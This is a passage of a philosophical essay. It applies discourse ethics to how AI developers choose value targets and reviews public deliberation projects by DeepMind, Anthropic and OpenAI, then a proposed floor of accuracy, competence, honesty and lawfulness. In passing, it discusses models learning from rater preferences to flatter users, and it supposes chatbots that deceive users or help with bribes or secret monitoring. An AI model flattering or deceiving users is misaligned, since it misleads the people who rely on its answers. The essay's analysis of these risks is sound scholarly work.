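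In *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, Monti (2026) argues that chatbots aren't participants in discussion in Habermas's sense. When a person makes a claim, she implies that it is true, that she has the standing to make it, and that she means it. Monti thinks a chatbot can do none of this, because it has no experience of the world, no place in society and no inner states for its words to express. On that view, nobody needs a chatbot's consent to a value target.

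Monti worries more about what chatbots do to the participants. People work out what they need partly in words that others supply, and a chatbot supplies many words without being answerable for them as a friend would be. This argument is philosophical, not empirical, but it raises a real difficulty for any test based on consent. If a million teenagers have learned from a chatbot to describe monitoring as care, their later acceptance of monitoring is poor evidence that the chatbot's value target is good.

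### Arguing and refusing to argue

Even if the rules of argument are unavoidable, they may have no consequences for conduct. Two executives privately discussing how to mislead their customers about a chatbot could be frank with each other, listen, and make no threats. They would be following every rule, and it is hard to see how that would commit them to being honest with the customers.

Apel would say that they have left people out. An executive who says "the customers won't notice" is claiming that this is true. A true claim has to withstand anyone's objections, so she must be ready to answer everyone, including the customers. But this gives her a reason to consider the customers' arguments, not to care about the customers. In the 1980s, the philosopher Albrecht Wellmer distinguished duties of rationality, which concern arguments regardless of who makes them, from moral duties, which concern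 people even if their arguments are bad.

Habermas concedes much of this. Critics had complained that his derivation was circular because the rules of argument were already moral rules. He answers that these rules are only duties people have while arguing, with no direct effect on what they do elsewhere. That answers the charge of circularity, but something else must then turn these duties into a moral principle, and line 5 of the derivation doesn't. He also accepts that people who agree on what is right may not do it, because their other motives can be stronger than good reasons, even when acting on those motives gives them a bad conscience.

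Apel also replies that anyone who asks whether a norm is binding has already chosen argument over force. This is true of a critic and of a developer who answers her, but it doesn't apply to the two executives, who never asked whether a norm was binding.

A company could also decline to discuss its value target with anyone. Habermas argued in 1983 that a sceptic can refuse to debate but cannot withdraw from the everyday life in which people explain themselves to one another, except through suicide or serious mental illness. That may be true of a hermit, but a company's managers can refuse to answer critics and still explain themselves to their families. Habermas also held that using language merely to get one's way depends on using it to reach understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that he never established this.

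So a company can avoid the argument by staying silent, but then it can't claim that its value target is right, only that the company uses it. Few AI companies seem content with that, since they publish principles and defend them.

### Who gets heard

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young argued in *Communication and the Other* (1996) that the usual norms of debate favour speech that is calm, assertive, formal and general, and that people mostly learn to talk this way through education and privilege. The political scientist Lynn Sanders added evidence from studies of American juries in *Against Deliberation* (1997). Although every juror formally had an equal chance to speak, men and people of higher status talked more and were more likely to lead.

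If the frightened mother's son discussed monitoring with a psychologist, a lawyer and his parents, he might say only that it would be creepy, while the lawyer would talk about proportionate interference with a minor's privacy. They may mean much the same thing, but the others will probably remember the lawyer's version, including any qualifications.

Young wanted discussions to make room for greeting, rhetoric and storytelling as well as argument. Sanders recommended testimony, in which people describe their experience without having to present it as a proposal for everyone. Habermas's rules don't forbid any of this, since rule 2 lets people express attitudes and needs. He says that (U) mentions each person's values as well as their interests so that particular groups' worldviews aren't neglected. In *Pluralizing Universal "Man"*, Gaon doubts that he can accommodate these worldviews and still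 call his principle unconditional. She argues that calling it unconditional requires him to assume an abstract participant, free of any particular history or attachment.

The philosopher Seyla Benhabib, who is sympathetic to both sides, replied to Young that stories belong in the discussion, but its conclusion still has to be justified with reasons. A law also binds people who were not moved by the story, and they are entitled to a justification they can follow. The same applies to a rule for a chatbot. The boy's account of how it feels to be watched may change everyone's mind, but the developer still has to turn it into an instruction and explain why parents should accept it.

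Habermas's early work praised the coffee houses and salons of the eighteenth century, where people in theory ignored rank, although nearly all the participants were educated men of property. After criticism from Nancy Fraser, he came to accept that a society has many overlapping publics, some of them made up of people whom the main one overlooks. In a public of their own, teenagers could work out what is wrong with monitoring before they face the lawyer. This is close to what standpoint theorists mean by achieving a standpoint.

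These replies improve discourse ethics, but they also show that we can't detect the problem using its rules alone. Everyone at the boy's table may be sincere, take equal turns and make no threats, and still not hear him. Young and Sanders need something very like Habermas's ideal to explain why this is bad, because if people had no claim to an equal hearing, it wouldn't matter that lawyers usually get a better one.

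### Conflict and consensus

Chantal Mouffe, a Belgian political theorist, attacks the aim of reaching agreement. In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), she argues that every political consensus is a temporary result of power and excludes someone. In her view, calling a consensus rational hides the people it excludes and makes their opposition look unreasonable. She doesn't think better procedures would help, because the conflicts come from passions and collective identities that argument can't remove.

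This is a useful warning about value targets. A company that announced principles "everyone could accept" would encourage people who reject them to think something is wrong with themselves. When some parents want secrecy and some teenagers want none, it would be more honest to take a vote, publish the result as a vote and let the losing side try again.

Discourse ethics is compatible with most of this. Apel treats full agreement as an ideal that people can approach but never reach, and he defends majority decisions that follow public discussion as the best available approximation. He also expects politicians to keep bargaining, since none of them can be sure that the others will play fair. But discourse ethics is not compatible with the claim that the ideal is useless, and Mouffe partly relies on an ideal herself. She wants opponents to treat each other as adversaries, not enemies to destroy,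 and she says adversaries share a commitment to liberty and equality even though they disagree about what these mean. She thinks this commitment comes from political allegiance, not from the nature of reason. If she is right, the standard still exists, but it binds only people who already belong to a democratic culture.

### A European story?

The American philosopher Amy Allen makes a similar point about history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that Habermas's case for (D) and (U) rests on a theory of modernisation in which societies learn as they develop. On this theory, European modernity seems to be the most advanced stage so far, and people who reason differently seem behind. The theory is an awkward basis for a standard meant to include everyone, particularly when companies in a few rich countries sell chatbots to the rest of the world.

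Habermas admits that (U) may contain assumptions peculiar to his own culture. He hopes to remove this suspicion by appealing only to the practice of argument, which he takes to exist in every society. But people can argue without arguing as equals. For example, everyone in a village council might be allowed to speak while only the elders decide which objections deserve an answer. A few paragraphs later, Habermas says that (U) also needs support from the theory of modernisation, which is the part of his argument that Allen objects to.

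In *The End of Progress* (2016), Allen holds that people can still be committed to equality and free discussion while admitting that they may have much to learn from others and that their justification for these ideals depends on a historical context. This view is close to Ashton's relativism and has the same weakness, since it gives someone outside that context no reason to agree.

Rainer Forst, a German philosopher who studied with Habermas, tries to avoid depending on the story of progress. He starts from a right to justification, which means that anyone who subjects people to a norm must justify it to each of them. A justification must be reciprocal, so nobody may claim what they refuse to others or simply assume that others share their values. It must also be general, so nobody affected may be left out. Forst thinks critics of colonialism rely on this right. When colonised people rejected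 what their rulers called progress, they were demanding that those rulers give them reasons they could accept. On this view, people who oppose a false idea of progress are already applying the standard.

Forst's version also deals better with stubborn people. (U) seems to give each person a veto, whereas Forst asks whether anyone could reject a norm for reasons that are reciprocal and general. A father who rejects limits on monitoring because he alone should decide what happens in his house claims an authority that he denies his wife, so his objection doesn't count. People still need judgment to tell which objections fail in this way, and the mother and son might both have objections that don't.

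Forst's reply to Allen is persuasive about people who protest, but less so about people who don't, such as a woman who thinks her husband's authority needs no justification. Forst says that she has a right to justification whether or not she claims it. Many of us would agree, but he is stating a moral conviction here, and someone who lacks it hasn't contradicted herself.

### Who sets the rules?

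Before they can begin to talk, people who accept everything so far must still decide who counts as affected, what the topic is, which language to use, how long to go on and who chairs. A developer who invites parents and teachers, but no teenagers, to discuss monitoring has influenced the result before anyone speaks. If an earlier discussion is supposed to settle these questions, it will need rules of its own, which would have to be settled in a still earlier discussion, and so on. If the developer settles them herself, the outcome reflects her standpoint.

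Apel and Habermas answer that nobody chooses the most general rules. Habermas adds that even the criteria for a good reason are open to discussion. But the general rules don't fix the length of a meeting, and Apel accepts that real discussions also need time limits, representatives and somebody in charge. He warns that a movement that tried to do without any authority would end up obeying a charismatic leader.

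Benhabib answers that people can challenge the rules of a discussion from within it. They start with whatever rules they have, and a participant who finds the agenda unfair can say so and ask the others to change it. As long as this remains possible, the regress does no harm, because nobody needs perfect rules at the start. For the same reason, a developer using strong objectivity could begin with an imperfect list of marginalised groups.

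The answer has the same gap in both places, because teenagers who are left out of the discussion can't challenge its agenda from within. Forst's right to justification helps because it belongs to everyone a norm affects, whether or not they were invited. The developer would have to publish whom she consulted and why, and respond to those she left out. She still has to decide at some point, because a frightened mother wants an answer tonight. Her decision will reflect her standpoint to some extent, and she should be ready to reopen it.

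### What is left of the foundation

Habermas hoped to show that a moral principle follows from arguing as such, which would have given critics of AI a foundation that holds for everyone. The derivation fails at line 5, and his later repairs depend on a view of history that many people reject. In the 1980s, Benhabib had already suggested giving up that ambition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thought (U) redundant and kept (D), supporting it with two openly moral premises, universal respect and egalitarian reciprocity. Roughly, these mean that everyone who can speak has a right to take part in moral conversation, and that all participants have the same right to raise topics and ask for reasons. She has acknowledged that these premises belong to a modern moral outlook.

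Critics of AI neutrality already accept something like the rules of free and equal discussion, because their complaints would be hard to understand otherwise. Green asks data scientists to argue openly about their principles. Harding wants real dialogue that starts from marginalised lives, and Haslanger objects to movements that silence the people they affect. Many developers have also committed themselves to something like these rules. A company that promises to benefit all of humanity will find it hard to explain why a boy's objection to being watched should not count.

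With these premises, a critic can say that a value target is worse if its makers can defend it only when certain people are excluded from the discussion. That is a reason to reject some targets and to change how developers choose the others. It doesn't rank two targets that both survive an open discussion, and it doesn't refute the father who believes that God put him in charge of his household. The critic can point out that the father has given his son no reason the boy could accept, but the father may reply that he never tried to find one.

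## How well have deliberation projects chosen values for AI?

A developer who accepts that the people her system affects should have a say in its values still has to find out what they would say. Researchers at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have each tested a way of doing this with a thousand people or more. Discourse ethics suggests judging each attempt by who took part, who set the questions, whether participants exchanged reasons or only voted, and whether the developer had to act on the result.

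### The Habermas Machine

DeepMind's Habermas Machine drafts statements that people with opposing views might all endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. The participants discussed British politics, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, so the project did not choose values for AI. However, a developer could use the same method to draft principles for a chatbot.

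Participants usually work in groups of five. Each privately writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and reasons for it. One language model turns these paragraphs into many candidate statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them. The system then runs a simulated election in which everyone's predicted ranking has equal weight. Its counting rule prevents two nearly identical statements from splitting their supporters and letting a less popular one win, as can happen in ordinary voting. The participants then rank the top statements themselves and write criticisms of the winner, and the system produces revised statements for another vote. One question takes about 15 minutes.

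Both models began as copies of Chinchilla, an older DeepMind language model. The drafting model learned from statements that participants had rated highly, and the predicting model learned from their rankings. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Gabriel co-wrote, reports that the training data came from 2,110 people recruited online, with too few over 65.

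To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to write the group's statements. They trained these mediators and promised them a bonus for every statement the group liked best. Participants modestly preferred the machine's statements to those of the amateur mediators, by 56 per cent to 44. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in how fairly they summarised people's opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

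Discussion through the machine also brought people's views closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement within a group by the gap between the percentages on each side of a question. If a group of five is split three to two, the gap is 60 − 40 = 20 points. If one of the two changes sides, it becomes 80 − 20 = 60 points. The average gap grew by about 8 points, as it would if one person moved from the minority to the majority in every fifth discussion. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

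In a comparison experiment, people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and their level of agreement did not change. But they couldn't reply to one another, so the experiment doesn't show how machine mediation compares with conversation. Views also converged in the rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so the benefit may come from any good mediator who consults people privately.

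The treatment of minorities is harder to judge. The researchers used software to place each text on a scale from disagreement to agreement, and modelled a group statement's position as

*s* = *wm* + (1 − *w*)*M*

where *m* is the position of the minority's opinions, *M* that of the majority's, and *w* the weight the minority received. Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average. In the first statements *w* was 0.29, exactly their share, and after the criticisms it rose to 0.36. But the people themselves moved the other way. The majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of discussions and the minority in only 20 to 26 per cent. So the minority gained ground in the text while losing supporters in the group.

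A minority here is also simply anyone who was outnumbered, which could be a landlord among four tenants. Standpoint theorists are concerned with people whom society marginalises, and the machine cannot identify them.

Finally, 200 people chosen to represent the British population met online for three weekly sessions in 2023. Support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60 to 75 per cent, support for making asylum easier from 39 to 51 per cent, and support for encouraging national pride from 42 to 57 per cent. Views on Brexit didn't change. Anyone who shares Vance's suspicions will wonder whether the machine swayed people. The researchers found no statistically significant link between the slant of its statements and the movement of opinion (*p* = .15), but there were too few groups to rule out a small effect.

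### A constitution from the public

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, applied public input directly to target B, a written set of principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults helped write a constitution for a chatbot. The sample matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which the recruiting company could not track.

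Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. After 30 votes they could add statements of their own. Participants contributed 1,127 statements. The researchers cut the list to 275, including 21 examples the researchers had written themselves. They removed duplicates, nonsense and offensive statements, as well as requests they thought a constitution could not fulfil, such as that the AI should report illegal activity.

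To choose among the rest, software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted. It then scored each statement *s* by multiplying the estimated chance of agreement in each group *g*:

GAC(*s*) = ∏ P(agree | *g*, *s*)

GAC stands for "group-aware consensus". The researchers kept the statements with the highest scores until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so a statement equally popular in both groups needed slightly more than 85 per cent support in each. A statement with 95 per cent support in one group and 60 per cent in the other would score 0.57 and fail, even if nine participants in ten belonged to the first group and overall support was therefore above 91 per cent.

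This rule is not neutral, because it gives a small group a near-veto over a large one, on the grounds that a constitution should be acceptable to both. The rule is close in spirit to discourse ethics and quite different from averaging, which would have accepted the statement.

Anthropic's post *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that about half of the ideas in the public's constitution matched those in the company's own. The public was free to choose any values, and its constitution put more emphasis than Anthropic's on objectivity, impartiality, and making the model accessible to people with disabilities. Critics have shown that asking for impartiality is itself a value judgment, but they haven't shown that it is a bad one.

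The researchers then trained one model on each constitution. The two did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. The public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of BBQ, a test of whether a model's answers rely on stereotypes. On contentious topics, it tended to recast the question in a positive way rather than refuse. These results show that a public constitution need not make a model worse, but Huang and colleagues say they had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution.

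### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. In February 2025, OpenAI said it had been running pilot studies on the document with about 1,000 people. That August, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reported a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to read English.

Each participant ranked four possible answers to between 5 and 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected, and explained the rankings. The participants did not discuss the Model Spec or read it through. OpenAI then had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers by applying the Spec. The participants agreed with the model about 80 per cent of the time. If that figure counts pairs of answers, guessing would have produced 50 per cent. As OpenAI points out, the model had already been trained on human preferences, so some of the agreement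 may come from that training and not from the Spec.

Disagreements were most common over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and an AI system turned these disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. Nobody asked the participants whether the proposals matched what they had meant.

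### Who took part, and who set the questions?

Under Habermas's principle (U), everyone affected by a norm must be able to accept it. None of these projects could include everyone, and they missed some groups systematically. DeepMind and Anthropic recruited only adults, so the boy whose mother wants to read his messages could not have taken part. Anthropic also screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends. A pilot without this filter had produced poor data, even though the researchers had tried other ways of explaining the topic. Such people can still be affected when an employer or a relative consults a chatbot about them. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) adds that some groups may be much less willing than others to accept AI mediation, and a study of volunteers will miss them.

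Another problem would remain even with a larger sample. Harding wants inquiry to start from marginalised lives, but a representative sample includes each group in proportion to its size. A sample of 1,002 Americans would include very few women whose right to stay in the country depends on a violent husband. One of them could have written a rule that the chatbot should find out what a woman can safely do before advising her to leave her husband, but the other participants would have voted on it without hearing why it mattered.

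DeepMind's researchers used a language model to generate questions from examples they had written, then removed questions likely to provoke offensive comments, leaving about 5,500. Nicolás Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), objects that this left the political agenda to the designers and their machine. The researchers' examples included horoscopes and corporate taxes but, he suggests, not the regulation of large technology companies. He accepts that a group could bring its own questions to the tool, so this is a fault of the experiments more than of the tool itself. Anthropic did better on this point because participants could propose rules. OpenAI did worse because its participants could respond only to the prompts and answers they were shown, although they could explain what they thought a good answer would need.

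### Reasons or only votes?

Palomo Hernández objects, more seriously, that participants in the Habermas Machine never speak to one another. They write, rank, criticise and rank again alone. He concludes that this is not deliberation, and that when people change their minds, it is because a machine has predicted what they will accept rather than because a fellow citizen has persuaded them.

This goes too far, because participants wrote down reasons as well as opinions, the group statements could include those reasons, and other people then criticised the statements. In a further experiment, participants preferred statements revised using their criticisms to statements revised without them, so the criticisms made a difference. Writing privately also protects people like the boy at a table with a lawyer, because nobody can interrupt him. But he can't ask the lawyer a question or learn from her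 answer that he had misunderstood her, and she sees only those of his reasons that the machine includes in the group statements.

Tessler and colleagues warn that language models can be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English. If the model wrongly predicts someone's preferences from her paragraph, the simulated election counts a vote she would not have cast. They suggest showing participants the model's predictions about them and letting them correct the errors, which would help a good deal.

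On this test the other two projects do worse. Anthropic's participants voted on statements and could add new ones, but Polis, as used in that project, gave them no way to answer an objection. OpenAI's participants gave reasons to OpenAI but not to one another. *Habermolt* (2026) moves further from conversation. It complains that people still have to read, write and come back as a discussion develops, and proposes that AI representatives deliberate for them. That would save time, but nobody would learn anything from the other participants, which is the defect Habermas found in Kant and would find in target C.

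Palomo Hernández also argues that the designers misunderstood Habermas by treating agreement as the product of a successful discussion. Habermas asks only that people be open to agreement, and in 2022 he called consensus "unattainable". A discussion that ends with both sides understanding why they disagree may have gone very well, but it is a failure by the standard of a machine trained to maximise endorsement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar objection from Volpe. The designers had already partly answered this objection by saying that a statement can record a "settled disagreement", which people endorse as a fair account of the discussion. That is possible, but the machine's training doesn't reward it for distinguishing such a statement from a vague one that everyone can read in their own way. The designers themselves expect that the method might produce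 short, bland statements in large groups.

He is less convincing when he says that the machine applies a utilitarian idea of fairness, adding up preferences to maximise the total. This was true of one version of a 2022 predecessor, but the later machine uses only the order in which people rank statements, partly because adding up strengths of preference rewards anyone who exaggerates. He also suspects that the research serves to improve Google's image. It may, but DeepMind has released its questions and data, so outsiders can check the results whatever its motives were.

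### Does public input justify the result?

According to *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025), Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argued more broadly in 2025 that three supposedly democratic techniques are not democratic: collecting moral judgments from a crowd, training on human feedback, and training on a constitution. People reasonably disagree about morality, so those on the losing side need either good grounds for thinking the result correct or a legitimate procedure for settling the matter. In Schuster and Kilov's view, these techniques provide neither.

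Steingrüber and Baum reply that this confuses the problem of deciding which values a system should have with the problem of building those values in. The three techniques solve only the second problem, and they work equally well whether philosophers or the public chose the values. Anthropic's experiment supports their reply, since the same training method produced one model from the company's constitution and another from the public's.

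The distinction is sound, but in practice developers often take only the second step. If a company hires raters and averages their scores without deciding anything beforehand, the averaging determines the outcome. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, surveyed the public documents on six families of models, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. He found that all the developers aimed at helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, but that it was often unclear who had chosen these aims, and that developers rarely specified what to do when they conflict. Schuster and Kilov's complaint is a fair criticism of that practice, though not of the techniques themselves.

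Steingrüber and Baum have their own doubts about democratic alignment. Its supporters may say that people know what is good for them, or that large groups judge well. But the claim about groups usually rests on Condorcet's theorem, which assumes that there is a correct answer, and many people favour a vote because they doubt that there is one. Experts could also vote among themselves.

A better argument is that a value target can coerce people. If everyone had to shop through an AI assistant that refused to buy meat, its developer would be forcing her morality on them, and a public decision might be needed to justify that. Steingrüber and Baum answer that people aren't coerced if they can easily switch to an assistant with other values. A variety of assistants might therefore protect people as well as a vote would. Variety protects users, but it doesn't protect the other people a system affects.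 With many chatbots to choose from, a mother can pick one that will help her read her son's messages, so the variety leaves him worse off.

They also describe a way for experts to act when they are unsure which moral theory is right. The experts give each theory *T* a probability *p*, score each option *a* by how good that theory considers it, and choose the option with the highest expected score:

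E(*a*) = Σ *p*(*T*) × score(*a*, *T*)

Suppose a developer assigns a probability of 0.6 to a theory under which helping the mother scores 2, and 0.4 to one under which it scores −5, while refusing scores 0 under both. Helping then has an expected score of 1.2 − 2 = −0.8, so the chatbot should refuse. The method is a useful discipline, but the developer chooses the probabilities and scores, and the boy has no more say in them than he had in her principles.

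Two of their objections apply directly to the three projects. The first is that any democratic procedure needs rules, and people can reasonably reject those too. Benhabib answered that participants can challenge the rules as they go, but none of these projects let them, though this would not be hard to fix. Participants in Anthropic's process, for example, could not vote on the 0.723 cut-off or restore a statement that a moderator had removed.

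The other objection is that people who disagree deeply will agree on too little to guide a system. The evidence on this is mixed. The median statement in Anthropic's process scored 0.70, which means most participants in both groups supported many rules. But a cut-off at about 85 per cent in each group keeps the rules that hardly anyone disputes and discards the ones people most need a procedure to decide.

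### Who has the last word?

None of these projects required a developer to adopt the results. DeepMind's project was research on a method. Anthropic trained a separate model on the public's constitution, and wrote in its model card for Claude 3 (2024) that it had added one principle from this work, on disability rights, to the constitution it actually used. OpenAI changed its Model Spec, but only where its own reviewers approved, and it said that changes to the highest-ranking rules were the least likely to be adopted. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still describes collective alignment as a way "to help keep humanity in control", which gives too much credit to a survey that the company can overrule.

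OpenAI had some good reasons for keeping control. Participants compared answers to one prompt at a time, and a rule that seems harmless in a single conversation might allow political manipulation on a large scale. A developer who knows this should say so, but she could say it to the participants and ask them to reconsider, as the rules of free discussion would require.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that a company cannot make its rules legitimate just by improving its internal procedures, because people also ask what right it has to make the rules. He compares company constitutions with Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. The board can make those decisions less arbitrary, but it cannot explain why Meta should be making them. Abiri wants rules with serious consequences to come from institutions that people already recognise,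 with an impartial body to hear complaints. But he treats a power as legitimate when people accept it as rightful, and people can accept an unjust power.

So the standard has guided some choices. It gave Anthropic a reason to prefer rules that both groups supported over rules that were merely popular, and it shows in some detail what each project should do differently. But it has not yet settled a contested question about a chatbot. OpenAI itself decided how to handle political and sexual content, where its participants disagreed most with its Spec.

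In an older case, discussion did decide a contested question about an algorithm. In the early 2000s, as Tessler and colleagues recount, American hospitals allocated kidneys for transplant partly by how many years of life a patient could expect to gain. Critics asked whether this was unfair to the old, and whether it ignored how urgently some patients needed a kidney. Patients, doctors and advocates argued over these points in public consultations, and after many rounds they produced a new formula that weighs ten factors. No formula could have been neutral between a young patient and an old one, but many patients and doctors praised this one, and it determined who received a kidney. The people involved already agreed that kidneys should go to the sick by some fair rule, and a developer can't assume that much agreement about secret monitoring. The process also took 20 years, far longer than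 an AI company now takes to replace a model.

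## Is there a minimum standard that critics of neutrality must accept too?

Few developers can spend 20 years negotiating a value target, so they might hope for a small set of standards that everyone in the dispute, including the critics, already accepts. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, propose four, which they call a floor: factual accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness. An AI system may adapt to its users' values above the floor but may not go below it, no matter how many users want it to.

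Kazeev and Phan make this proposal because they distrust target A, the averaged preferences of raters. Raters tend to reward answers that agree with them, so a model that learns from their choices learns to flatter. Following people's preferences can also help bad practices continue. In a survey Kazeev and Phan cite, fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said taking a bribe at work is never justifiable. A model that adapted to such views might help people arrange bribes.

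The system's goal is competence, which means solving the user's actual problem. The other three items limit how it may pursue that goal. The system looks for the most competent answer that is accurate, honest and lawful, and refuses if there is none. It doesn't weigh the limits against the goal, so it may not lie, however useful the lie would be.

Kazeev and Phan respond to the charge, which they associate with *Label from Somewhere*, that a universal floor hides its authors' own position. They concede that any defence they give comes from within a tradition, but argue that developers can check each item against something other than what people prefer: accuracy against reality, competence against outcomes, honesty against the model's own beliefs, and lawfulness against how predictably officials apply the rules. There is no such check on which gender roles are right, so developers could only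 count opinions.

This is a reasonable reply to someone who thinks that a standard's origin discredits it. But an external benchmark shows only that people can measure something, not that it should matter. People can measure height without consulting anyone's preferences, but that doesn't mean AI should favour tall people. So we also need a reason to care about each item.

### Testing the four items

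Accuracy most easily qualifies as a minimum standard. A critic who calls a company's claim to neutrality false is already relying on it, as Green does when he cites figures for wage theft. Trump's order against "woke AI" also demands truthfulness, so opponents in that dispute share this standard.

The benchmark for accuracy is also hard to flatter. Kazeev and Phan recommend scoring a model's forecasts by rules under which it does best by stating its real estimate. The Brier score is one example. If an event has probability *p* and the model announces *q*, its expected penalty is

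*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²

which is smallest when *q* = *p*. The model gains nothing by moving *q* towards what its audience would like to hear. However, somebody still has to choose the events, and accurate forecasts of recorded crime can still ignore wage theft.

A critic who makes claim 3, that calling a target neutral hides its values and serves the powerful, also relies on honesty, since she expects her audience to object to being misled. She need not think that lying is always wrong. But she can hardly want millions of people to depend on a chatbot that deceives them whenever its maker approves of the cause, because the maker may be the company she is criticising.

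Kazeev and Phan would test honesty by rewording questions and checking whether the model's stated confidence still matches its internal probabilities. A prejudiced model would pass if it accurately reported its confidence in its prejudiced claims. They also count "strategically incomplete" answers as dishonest, but distinguishing a misleading omission from a harmless one requires some view of what is important.

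Competence is more contested. Kazeev and Phan admit that somebody has to choose which outcome counts, since one person may judge a school by its pupils' later earnings and another by their independence. They answer that the user's goal settles this, and if the goal is contested, the choice goes beyond the minimum standard. But following the user's goal means taking the user's side. When the mother asks how to read her son's messages in secret, the competent answer is a method that works, and her son's goals don't count because he isn't the user.

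They also suggest judging relationship advice by "relational repair". For the woman whose husband hits her, this measure could reward advice that keeps the marriage together. A critic can agree that competence is good and still dispute almost any way of measuring it.

Kazeev and Phan use "lawfulness" to mean the rule of law, under which officials apply predictable rules equally to everyone, including the state. Critics have reason to accept part of this. Green, for example, objects to police who enforce the law selectively.

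But a government can apply an unjust law uniformly. Suppose a law ends a foreign wife's right to stay in the country as soon as she leaves her husband, with no exceptions, and she asks a chatbot how to avoid immigration officials until she can find a lawyer. The law would still do very well by Kazeev and Phan's benchmark. They say that most lawbreaking is self-interested and not a protest against injustice, which is probably true but doesn't settle how the chatbot should answer her.

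The items can also conflict. If a law requires models to assert something false, no answer is both lawful and honest. Kazeev and Phan say that the developer must then either obey or leave the market, but they don't say which. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues more generally that developers still have to apply written principles to particular cases, which requires weighing values against one another.

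### Does everyone need the floor?

Kazeev and Phan also argue from target C, coherent extrapolated volition. Yudkowsky asks what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, so his procedure already counts accuracy and competence as improvements. Kazeev and Phan conclude that half of the floor is built into target C and that developers can test that half today. This is a good argument against anyone who favours target C, much as an appeal to the presuppositions of argument is good against anyone who argues.

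Target C doesn't presuppose the other half of the floor. If idealised humanity approved of kind lies, an AI that followed its wishes would tell them, but the floor forbids them. Kazeev and Phan defend the whole floor by arguing that achieving almost any set of goals requires it, which they call "an objectivity of means, not of ends". But if honesty is only a means, there is nothing wrong with a lie that serves everybody's goals. They mention that exaggerating a runner's chances may get her to train for the marathon. To forbid such a lie, they need the moral conviction that deceiving people wrongs them even when it helps them. Many critics share that conviction, but no external benchmark establishes it.

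Not everyone needs honesty and lawfulness to get what they want, either. Kazeev and Phan themselves say that corrupt elites depend on secrecy and selective rules.

Kazeev and Phan's floor also excludes less than they would like. They say their commitments keep an AI from endorsing domestic violence, but their own test allows a value to vary from place to place if no external benchmark favours either side and both sides respect the floor. In a country where the law lets husbands beat their wives, a chatbot could describe the injuries accurately, sincerely approve of the beating and break no law. They could reply that beating leads to bad outcomes, but this assumes the wife's outcomes matter as much as her husband's. Benhabib's premise of universal respect would exclude the beating, but the floor contains no such premise.

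Claims 1 and 2 therefore apply to the minimum standard: it isn't free of values, and it reflects its authors' standpoint. Claim 3 could apply too if a company used the word "objective" to avoid defending its choice of outcomes or its obedience to a particular law. Still, a critic has reason to demand accuracy and honesty from any system, because without them she can't find out what it is doing. A chatbot that announces its politics can also be accurate and honest, so this is not a reason to prefer neutrality to open partisanship.

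### Neutral towards what?

Another way to save neutrality is to define it relative to a purpose. Phillips-Brown (2023), in *Algorithmic neutrality*, says that a system is neutral only if values outside its aim play no part in its results. A tour guide who is supposed to show visitors the local sights isn't neutral if he takes them to shops that pay him. A search engine aims at relevance, so Google wasn't neutral if it favoured its own shopping service over more relevant competitors, as the European Union found when it fined the company €2.42 billion.

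Phillips-Brown thinks that complete neutrality is usually impossible, because aims such as relevance have several dimensions. Suppose a child who is curious about hurricanes searches for the word. One page is more informative, explaining in detail how hurricanes form, and another briefly describes a well-known one, Hurricane Katrina. Relevance alone doesn't determine how much weight to give informativeness and familiarity, so the designer has to bring in some other value.

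Choosing at random doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a newspaper will interview one of six candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans. If it draws from all six names, each candidate has an equal chance, but the Democrats have only a one-in-three chance of getting the interview. If it draws a party first, the parties have equal chances, but each Democrat has a one-in-four chance and each Republican a one-in-eight chance.

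Phillips-Brown then distinguishes two effects of outside values. They *override* relevance when they put a less relevant page above a more relevant one, and *supplement* it when they settle an order that relevance leaves open. Supplementing is unavoidable, so it is pointless to complain that a search engine has values. But people can reasonably complain about which values it has, and about overriding, which the designer could have avoided. This answers a question Antony raised in 1993 about the bias paradox: if bias is everywhere, what are critics complaining about?

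The answer helps less in choosing a value target, because the target is the system's aim. A model that faithfully followed a set of racist principles could count as neutral relative to them. Phillips-Brown acknowledges in a note that an aim may itself favour some groups. So critics can't use his account to rank value targets, but they can use it to make a precise charge against a company that lets revenue override its published principles.

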